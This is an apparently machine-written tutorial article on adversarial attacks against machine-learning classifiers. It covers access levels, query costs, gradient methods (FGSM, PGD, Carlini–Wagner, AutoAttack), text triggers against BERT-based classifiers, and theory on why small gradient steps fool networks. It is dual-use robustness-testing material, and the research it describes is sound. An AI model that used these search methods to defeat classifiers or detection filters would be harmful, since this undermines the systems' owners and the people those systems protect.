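# Finding adversarial inputs with gradients and with partial access to a model's internals

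## Adversarial inputs and the levels of access to a model

An adversarial input is an input chosen by search to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs for neural networks using the model's gradient. Attackers run these searches to get past a model, while developers and testers run them to find its failures before attackers do.

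One harmless example is a classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". In *TextAttack*, which presents a software library for finding adversarial inputs, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a classifier built on the language model BERT that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When a search program replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence, though a human reader would see almost no change in meaning.

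### A search under a constraint

Behind this example is an optimisation problem. The searcher wants

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in A} L(M(x), y)$$

where *M* is the model, *y* the output the searcher wants, and *A* the set of allowed inputs. *L* is the loss, a number measuring how far the model's output is from the wanted one. This is the targeted form of the problem. In the untargeted form any wrong answer will do, so the searcher maximises the distance from the original answer instead. With only two labels the two forms come to the same thing.

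Without the set *A*, the problem is trivial, because anyone can get the answer "negative" by writing a bad review.

For images, the usual constraint limits the distance from a real photograph *x*. The searcher may add any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a fixed limit. In one common version, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each value may change by at most 0.05, and all of them may change at once. A photograph of a cat altered this little still shows a cat, so any other answer is an error. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, that the published evaluations assume the correct answer stays the same without checking it.

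A searcher can't change a word by a small fraction, as they can a pixel, and must either replace it or leave it alone. Some searches therefore allow only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, as in the "Spotless" example. Others leave the original text unchanged and allow any tokens before or after it.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, took this second route against a film-review classifier. They minimised the average loss over many reviews to find three words that would make the classifier label any positive review as negative. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". With those words in front, the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. With one added word it fell to 46%, and with ten it fell to 13%.

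These numbers depend on which words Wallace and colleagues allowed the search to use. They barred a list of sentiment words, because otherwise the search could have put "amazing" in front of a bad review. When the goal was to make the model label negative reviews as positive, the search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. "Comedy" was not on the list, though it is arguably not neutral in a film review.

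A stricter set *A* generally makes the attack less effective. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that a simple filter can easily catch nonsense strings, so later researchers looked for natural-sounding triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that the most effective of these reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy to 8.55%, slightly less damage than unconstrained triggers did. How natural the triggers were depends on the measure. Their word frequencies were much closer to those of ordinary reviews, but one grammar checker still found 12.5 errors per hundred words in them, compared with 15.6 in the nonsense triggers.

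### From a review to a label

What a searcher can learn from the model depends on which of its internal numbers they can see, so the stages of the computation need names. BERT is a transformer, the network design that most current language models use. It first splits a review into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces. The model then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. In the smaller standard version of BERT, this list has 768 numbers.

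The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates every position in the text with information from the other positions, and an attention weight is the share that one position contributes to another's update. In the update for "performance", "Perfect" might have a weight of 0.4 and "the" a weight of 0.05, with all the weights adding up to 1. A hidden activation is any intermediate value computed along the way, but the term usually means the list of numbers that a layer passes on for each token, which reflects the surrounding words as well as the token itself.

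At the end comes one raw number for each possible output, called a logit. The review classifier has two of them. A chatbot has one for every token in its vocabulary, at every step of its answer. A formula called softmax turns logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4.6 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of about 99% and 1%, because e^4.6 ≈ 99.5 and e^0 = 1. The logarithm of a probability is called a log-probability, and a common loss is the negative log-probability of the wanted output. For a searcher who wants "negative", this loss is about 4.6 when the review begins with "Perfect" and close to 0 when it begins with "Spotless".

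A forward pass computes the model's output from its input. A backward pass starts from the loss and computes the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the input changes. These numbers are pixel values for an image and embedding values for text. Having to use embeddings causes much of the difficulty in finding adversarial text.

### What one query returns

A query is one input sent to the model and one answer received. At the lowest level of access, the answer is only a label or, from a chatbot, a piece of text. Most words that could replace "Perfect" would leave the answer at "positive", and the searcher would not learn which ones had come close to changing it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that this level of access matters most outside the laboratory, because deployed systems rarely reveal more.

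With score access, each query also returns logits, probabilities or a loss value. Suppose one synonym leaves the review at 97% positive and another brings it down to 80%. The label is the same for both, but the searcher now knows to build on the second. Suya and colleagues separate services that return scores for every class from those that return only the top few. This distinction matters for a classifier with thousands of labels, but not for one with two, since subtracting one probability from 1 gives the other. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial image service that listed at most ten labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to one.

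The next level of access is to attention weights and hidden activations, which provide much more information. The five-word review occupies seven positions in BERT, counting a marker at each end. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of attention weights, and each layer outputs 768 activations per position. A single query could therefore return 12 × 12 × 7 × 7 = 7,056 attention weights and 12 × 7 × 768 = 64,512 hidden activations, counting only the layers' outputs. These values all describe this one review, so the searcher has to send another query to see how they would change with a different first word.

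Full access means having the model's weights, the numbers set by training that define the model. The searcher can then compute everything described above, plus the gradient. For this review, one forward and one backward pass give 5,376 rates of change, one for each embedding number. The searcher can also run the model on private hardware, where nobody can limit or monitor the queries. In some models, however, the gradient is useless for finding adversarial inputs even though they still exist. This is called gradient masking. A developer can cause it deliberately, for instance by adding a step to the model that has no usable derivative.

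More access to a model cannot make the best possible search worse, because the searcher can always ignore the extra information. But a particular search method can easily fail to benefit from it. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based method to image classifiers that reveal only the top label and its score, and a method that used only the label mostly outperformed it. The label-only method did better because researchers had put more work into that problem, not because the score did any harm.

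In practice, the middle levels of access are often missing. Among the models that *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) connects to its search software, only language models with local weights expose all three of logits, attention weights and hidden activations. Through the same software, a local classifier gives only its class logits, and a language model behind a remote interface returns only text.

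A stand-in model falls outside this order. It is a model with open weights that the searcher uses in place of the target to obtain gradients or scores. To fool someone else's review classifier, a searcher could train their own on public film reviews, find an adversarial input for it, and hope that the input also works on the target. This needs no information from the target, and it may be the only option when the searcher cannot send test queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must get past a victim's detection system on the first attempt. The chance of success depends on how similar the stand-in is to the target.

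### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual names for these levels come from software testing. White-box access means access to the model's weights, and therefore to its gradients and every intermediate value. Grey-box access covers some internal or numerical information, such as scores, attention weights or hidden activations, but not the model's weights or gradients. Black-box access covers only ordinary outputs.

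Authors disagree on where one level of access ends and the next begins, and most of the confusion is about scores. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as receiving the probability of every class, and treat anything less as a restricted variant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies probabilities as grey-box access, along with hidden activations. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) classifies even label-only queries as grey-box, because any query extracts something from the target. Its black-box category therefore includes only attacks that use stand-in models.

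| | Labels only | Scores | Stand-in model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | black | black | black |
| Suya and colleagues | black | black | black |
| NIST | black | black | black |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | black | black | black |
| Casper and colleagues | black | grey | black |
| Zhang and colleagues | grey | grey | black |

NIST also reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, so a searcher who has the weights but not the data counts as grey-box. Brendel and colleagues avoided the colour terms and named each kind of search after the information it uses: gradients, scores, final decisions or a substitute model. Their naming is safer because a "black-box" method may use thousands of logits per query in one paper and a single word in another.

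### What a search costs

Queries are the natural measure of the effort needed to attack a model behind a remote interface, because the owner can charge for them, limit them and notice unusual ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image classifier that cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, so a search of a million queries cost about $2,400.

A searcher who holds the weights sends no queries to anyone, so the search is measured in forward passes instead. One query to a classifier takes one forward pass, while a chatbot's reply takes roughly one for every token it writes. A backward pass involves about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so a search that uses gradients needs more computation per step, and counting only steps makes it look more efficient than it is.

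Counting total computation in elementary arithmetic operations makes both kinds of pass comparable, as well as models of different sizes. In their comparison of search methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif capped each run at 3 × 10^17 operations, including those of any auxiliary model. Suya and colleagues prefer to compare methods at equal running time, because time is what an attacker actually spends. But running time also depends on how the search is programmed. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the same search with two pieces of software, for 500 steps each on the same type of hardware. One took about 60 minutes and the other about 149, and they ended at nearly the same loss.

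None of these units measures the time a person spends thinking up inputs and trying them out, though that time can be the easiest resource to obtain. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The people who made those 100 pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, without running any optimisation.

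A success rate means little unless it is reported with one of these measures of search effort, because a long enough search can succeed with almost no information about the model. The five-word review has five positions where a word can be replaced, and some 30,000 tokens to try in each. If any single replacement changes the label to "negative", a searcher who sees only labels can find it within 150,000 queries by trying them all. With two replacements at once, there are about nine billion combinations, too many to try in practice. Better access makes existing adversarial inputs easier to find but does not create new ones.

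Success rates alone don't show how many more queries an attack needs when the attacker sees less of a model's output. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one image classifier at three levels of access, each time trying to produce a particular wrong label within the same limit on changes to the image. The attack succeeded for 99.2% of images when they could see all the probabilities, 93.6% when they could see only the top label and its probability, and 90% when they could see only the top label, though they tested that last case on 100 images instead of 1,000. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624 and then to 2.7 million. At $2.40 per thousand queries, attacking a single image would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with only the top label.

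## How a gradient leads to an adversarial input

A searcher can compute the input gradient of a model's score as well as of its loss. For a score *s* and input numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

$$\nabla s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

If an entry in the gradient is positive, raising the corresponding input number raises the score, and if it is negative, raising the number lowers the score. The further the entry is from zero, the stronger the effect. This holds only for small changes, because the gradient can change as the input changes.

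A model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is

$$s = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where relu(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Many image classifiers apply this function in nearly every layer. The model answers "positive" when *s* is above 0. At the input (0.9, 0.5), both brackets equal 0.4, so *s* = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the answer is "positive". The searcher wants to turn it into "negative" with a small change to the two numbers.

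### Computing the gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. The chain rule finds how an early quantity affects a later one by multiplying the rates of change along each path between them and adding the products.

Call the first bracket *a* and the second *b*. Both are positive, so each relu returns its input unchanged, and near this point *s* = 2*a* − *b*. A small rise in *a* therefore raises *s* at a rate of 2, and a small rise in *b* changes it at a rate of −1. One step further back, *x*₁ raises both *a* and *b* at a rate of 1, while *x*₂ lowers *a* and raises *b*. Putting the routes together gives

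$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1} = 2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 1 = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_2} = 2 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 1 = -3$$

so the gradient is (1, −3). If *a* had been negative, the first relu would have returned 0 for every nearby input, and the route through *a* would have dropped out of both sums.

A searcher who sees only scores can find the same numbers by changing one input number at a time. Raising *x*₁ to 0.91 moves *s* from 0.4 to 0.41, and raising *x*₂ to 0.51 instead moves it to 0.37. Including the original input, that takes three queries, and an input with *n* numbers takes *n* + 1. The image classifier Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price of the commercial service mentioned earlier, a single gradient would cost about $644, although one can be estimated from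 fewer queries.

Backpropagation takes much less computation because it shares work between inputs. In the example, it computed the rates 2 and −1 only once and used them for both *x*₁ and *x*₂. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, show why this advantage holds for models of any size. A model is a program made of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with only a few arguments. The backward pass visits every link between an operation and one of its arguments once, and does a fixed amount of arithmetic there. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the program, however many inputs there are.

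The size of the constant depends on what one counts. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that computing all the derivatives of a polynomial takes at most five times as many operations as computing the polynomial, if both computations are as short as possible. Gasnikov and colleagues state this bound with a factor of three, but they count only multiplications and divisions in which neither argument is a constant. For programs in general, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) cites a book by Griewank and Walther for a limit of six and a typical value between two and three. So for Inception v3, arithmetic equivalent to about three forward passes replaces 268,204 queries.

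Backpropagation requires enough memory to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass, and access to the program that computes the function. It doesn't work on a function whose values come from a physical measurement or from someone else's server, so gradients normally require white-box access.

A relu has no single rate of change where its input is exactly 0, because the function has a corner there. Software has to pick a value, and an inconsistent choice can give a wrong answer. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of |*t*| − |*t*|, which is 0 everywhere, though applying the chain rule carelessly can return a slope of 2 at *t* = 0. Gradients still take little computation when a function has corners. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound on that computation to such functions.

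### The best single step

Suppose the searcher may change each number by at most 0.11. The gradient is (1, −3), so to lower *s* they should lower *x*₁ and raise *x*₂, and there is no reason to use less than the full 0.11 on either. The new input is (0.79, 0.61), where *s* = 2 × 0.18 − 0.40 = −0.04, and the answer becomes "negative". The other three ways of moving both numbers by 0.11 all fail:

| Change to *x*₁ | Change to *x*₂ | New score |
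|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| +0.11 | +0.11 | 0.18 |
| −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| +0.11 | −0.11 | 0.84 |

A searcher could try all four combinations for two inputs, but *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. The searcher can use the gradient to choose one without trying any.

The same reasoning works for any model and any loss. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss at the input *x*. For a small change δ,

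$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each term in the sum contains only one coordinate of δ, so the searcher can minimise the terms separately. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the lowest value of *g*ᵢδᵢ is −ε|*g*ᵢ|, which the searcher gets by moving coordinate *i* the full distance against the sign of *g*ᵢ. The best step is therefore

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

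and it lowers the loss by about ε times the sum of the |*g*ᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Their formula has a plus sign because they raised the loss on the correct label instead of lowering the loss on a wanted one.

In the two-input example, the formula predicts a fall of 4ε, or 0.44 for ε = 0.11. The prediction is exact because both relus stay on throughout the step. Any ε above 0.1 would have been enough.

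A different limit changes the best step. Under the limit on single coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂ move equally far even though *x*₂ has three times the effect, because moving *x*₁ takes nothing away from *x*₂. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ, the two compete for the same allowance, and the searcher should spend more of it on *x*₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best step then points directly against the gradient:

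$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

It lowers the loss by about ε‖*g*‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

The sign step in the example had a Euclidean length of 0.156. A step of the same length against the gradient leads to about (0.851, 0.648), where *s* is −0.092, lower than the −0.04 that the sign step reached. But this step moves *x*₂ by 0.148, more than the limit of 0.11 per coordinate would allow.

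Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign step on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25, a simple classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. For a model whose score is just a weighted sum of pixels, the approximation above is exact, so no other change within the limit can move the score further toward the wrong answer. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% errors to 99%. Far smaller changes to each pixel can fool a model on larger images, because the small effects of many pixels add up. In the researchers' best-known example, a change of 0.007 per value made a network mislabel a photograph.

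### Repeating the step

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance. That can fail even with two inputs. Take a second toy model with the score

$$s = |x_1 - 0.45| + |x_2 - 0.40| - 0.02$$

and start at (0.5, 0.5), where *s* = 0.13. The gradient is (1, 1), so the sign step lowers both numbers by the same amount. Once they have fallen by 0.05, *x*₁ has reached its best value, and from there on it undoes whatever *x*₂ gains. The score never gets below 0.03, whatever the length of the step.

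Recomputing the gradient after every step of 0.02 works better. After three steps both numbers are 0.44, and the gradient's sign for *x*₁ has flipped. *x*₁ then moves back and forth around 0.45 while *x*₂ keeps falling. After five steps the input is (0.44, 0.40) and *s* is −0.01, though neither number has moved by more than 0.1.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is this procedure with a fixed limit on the total change. Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the sign step on images when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test of a classifier. For an image with a limit of ε on every pixel value, it works as follows:

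1. Choose a random starting image within ε of the original.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α against the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is used up. Then, if the budget allows, start again from another random image and keep the best result.

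In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_A\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\big)$$

where Π_A stands for the projection onto the set *A* of allowed inputs.

The first toy model shows why the random start matters. At (0.55, 0.60) its score is −0.15, so the answer is "negative". Suppose the searcher wants "positive" and may change each number by up to 0.1. Because *x*₁ is smaller than *x*₂, the first relu is off and the gradient is (−1, −1), so the searcher lowers both numbers. This raises the score only to 0, where the second relu also switches off and the gradient becomes (0, 0). The input (0.65, 0.50) is also within the limit and has a score of 0.15. PGD reaches it from any starting point where *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, which is about 28% of the allowed square. The probability that at least one of ten random starts succeeds is therefore about 96%.

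Gradient search turned out to be more reliable than this on real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other search that uses only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.

They also compared a single step with many steps, using classifiers that they had trained on adversarial inputs to make them harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the limit was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier was right on 87.3% of the unaltered images, 56.1% after one sign step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. A tester who tried only the single step would therefore have overestimated this classifier's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. On handwritten digits with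 a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% after one step and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, which took up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a limit that somebody has already chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label *t*. For changes measured by Euclidean length, they minimised

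$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where *Z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*. The inner difference is a margin: it shows how far the wanted label's logit lies below the highest of the others. When it falls below 0, the model gives the wanted label. With κ = 0 the search has no reason to go further, while a larger κ makes it look for an input that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

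In the first toy model, *s* can serve as the margin. The closest input to (0.9, 0.5) at which *s* reaches 0 is (0.86, 0.62), at a distance of 0.126. An attack of this kind would stop there, whereas PGD with a larger limit would continue past it.

The constant *c* sets the balance between the two goals. If it is too small, the search stays too close to the original to change the label, and if it is too large, the search makes a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* for each image, halving the range each time. They ran 10,000 gradient steps per value, or 200,000 in total, although the search usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps for a value.

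They also replaced the projection by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number *w*, and searching over *w*. This keeps pixels from getting stuck beyond the end of their range, where the gradient is zero, as can happen with clipping. With the best loss functions, the choice of method made little difference.

The choice of loss mattered far more. Softmax flattens out as probabilities approach 0 or 1. A probability *p* changes with its own logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. Carlini and Wagner compared two losses that differed only in whether they used the margin between probabilities or between logits. With a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the search succeeded on 44% of handwritten digit images using probabilities and on all of them using logits. With the hardest wrong label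 for each image, it succeeded on 18% using probabilities and 100% using logits.

Defensive distillation, a well-regarded defence, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network in a way that makes its logits up to about 100 times larger. The probabilities then lie so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounds their gradients to exactly zero. The sign step uses only the gradient's sign, so it works with a tiny gradient but not with zero. The gradients of the logits were still usable, and the new attack used them to succeed on every image, so defensive distillation was a case of gradient masking.

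On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner also compared the sign step with a version of their attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. The table gives success rates, with the average largest change among successful attempts in brackets.

| Wanted label | One sign step | Repeated sign steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) |
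| A random wrong label | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |
| The least likely label | 0% | 98% (0.03) | 100% (0.01) |

One gradient step is enough if any wrong label counts as success, but it almost never produces a particular label out of a thousand. Carlini and Wagner searched for the best step length for every image, so a badly chosen length doesn't explain the failures. Repeating the step fixes nearly all of them. Carlini and Wagner's own attack mainly makes the change to the image smaller, and it takes about ten times as long to run as the repeated sign steps.

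### Standard tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all three methods as baselines but no longer consider any one of them a sufficient test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving it, Auto-PGD continues from the best input found so far.

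They also proposed a new loss, which the searcher tries to raise:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*_y is the logit of the correct label, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 8 and 0, where the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −0.2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.2, so a defence cannot weaken this loss just by scaling up its logits, as it can with the plain logit margin.

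Croce and Hein combined four searches into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the usual loss and one with a targeted form of the new loss. The third looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth uses only the model's output scores. When they used it to retest more than 50 published classifiers, accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points below the published figure for 13 of them.

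AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of classifiers built to resist adversarial inputs, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It finds failures that a long run of PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both tests for classifiers of ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. The choice of test can also change which classifier ranks higher. One classifier was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

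Many researchers use attacks that need less computation. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical setting for PGD, running 20 steps from each of three random starts, with each step a quarter of the limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a shortened AutoAttack that uses 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images, and leaves out one of the four searches. The shortened version overestimated accuracy by about half a percentage point.

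Even the full AutoAttack package gives only an upper estimate of a model's accuracy under attack, since a better search might find more failures. *Auto-ART* (2026) mentions one attack that outdid AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object to ranking classifiers at a single value of ε. When they varied ε under a Euclidean limit, 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose plotting accuracy against the size of the change instead, using a mix of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, as Carlini and Wagner's does. Under the Euclidean limit, their mix did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 classifiers, using 4,000 forward and backward passes per image where AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

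The results of a standard attack also depend on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations at equal numbers of passes, scoring each by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A classifier tested with the weaker version could look much safer than it is.

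## Why a small step along the gradient works, and when it misleads

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the sign step in 2014, argued that a network is easy to fool because it behaves much like a plain weighted sum. The usual explanation at the time was instead that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so that wrong answers lie scattered among the right ones in tiny pockets.

### The linearity argument

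The score of a weighted sum is *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, and its input gradient is simply the list of weights. The argument starts from such a model and has four premises:

1. The limit ε applies to each input number separately, so having more input numbers does not tighten it.
2. The score depends on very many of these numbers, with weights of average size *m*.
3. The searcher knows the sign of every weight and can move each number in the direction that helps.
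4. A neural network is close to a weighted sum over the length of the step.

The first three premises imply that the sign step moves the score by ε*mn*. No input value changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to *n*. The fourth premise extends this to networks, with the gradient in place of the weights.

Suppose that a model has 10,000 inputs, that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the searcher may change each input by 0.01. If the searcher takes the signs from the gradient, every input pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

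$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

If the searcher picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel out. The change that remains has a typical size (its standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

Following the gradient's signs is 100 times as effective as making a random change, and 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. Trying many random changes hardly helps, since only about one in 3.5 million would move the score by at least 0.05 in the wanted direction. For an Inception v3 image, which has 268,203 numbers, the ratio would be about 518.

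The ratio is exactly √*n* only if all the weights are the same size. In general, it is the sum of |*w*ᵢ| divided by the Euclidean length of *w*. For 10,000 weights drawn from a bell curve, the ratio is about 80. If the score depends on a single input, the ratio is 1, and a searcher who guesses the sign is right half the time.

The same cancelling makes training on random noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a random change of +ε or −ε in every pixel. The classifier still misclassified 86.2% of sign-step images, compared with 89.4% for one without this training. Training on sign-step images instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

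Whether a change of 1.0 matters depends on how large the score usually is. If each input value is +1 or −1 and unrelated to the weights, the score is a sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01, and its typical size is 1. Changing every value by 0.01 can flip the answer for about two thirds of inputs, and changing every value by 0.03 can flip it for nearly all of them. But if every value had the same sign as its weight, the score would be 100, and a change of 1.0 would not flip the answer. So the argument works only if the ordinary score is small compared with ε*mn*, which linearity doesn't guarantee.

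### How linear are real networks?

Networks are partly linear by design, because functions such as the relu, which is a straight line on either side of its corner, make them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the direction of the sign step and plotted a trained network's logits for all ten digits. The plots were straight lines with a few bends. Once the network's answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of step lengths, which does not fit the idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets.

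The sign step also caused errors in a network that is far from linear, whose units, called radial basis functions, respond strongly only near one point. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 79.3% for a simple linear classifier. However, this kind of network generalises poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted the sign step had high error rates even on their training images.

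The fourth premise holds only to a limited extent. If the straight-line approximation held over the whole allowed distance, repeating the step would gain nothing, but in the attacks described in the previous section, repeated steps found many adversarial inputs that a single step had missed.

### Theorems about random networks

Theorists have proved versions of the fourth premise for networks with random weights, which is how a network starts out before training. The basic proof takes a fixed input *x* with numbers of about size 1, so that its Euclidean length is √*n*. It draws the weights from a bell curve, scaled so that the signals stay at about the same size from layer to layer. For large *n*, it then shows that three things are very likely:

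- The score *f*(*x*) is no larger than some constant that does not depend on *n*.
- The gradient is no shorter than some other constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within a fairly large distance of *x*.

A step of constant length against the gradient is then enough to make a positive score negative. This step is about 1/√*n* times as long as the input vector. In the example with 10,000 inputs of +1 or −1, the input vector has length 100 and the step has length 1.

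The third condition matters because it limits the error of the straight-line approximation. For any change *u*,

$$|f(x+u) - f(x) - u\cdot\nabla f(x)| \le \lVert u\rVert \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \lVert u\rVert} \lVert \nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x)\rVert$$

A relu network can meet this condition, even though its gradient jumps whenever a relu switches on or off, because a short step switches very few relus. In a network with 10,000 inputs, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction changes the input to a first-layer relu by about 0.01. That input is typically about 1 in size, so only about three relus in a thousand switch.

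Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They showed that the gradient keeps at least a certain length everywhere near *x*. Even if the gradient's direction changes, a searcher who takes tiny steps and recomputes it each time therefore keeps making progress until the network's output changes sign.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) reduced the search to one step and allowed much wider networks. They tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs for each size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single step flipped the sign every time. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though these had to be larger.

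*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to more layers. The bound on the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The result fails for very deep networks, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of *n* can compute an almost constant function, so no nearby input has a different answer.

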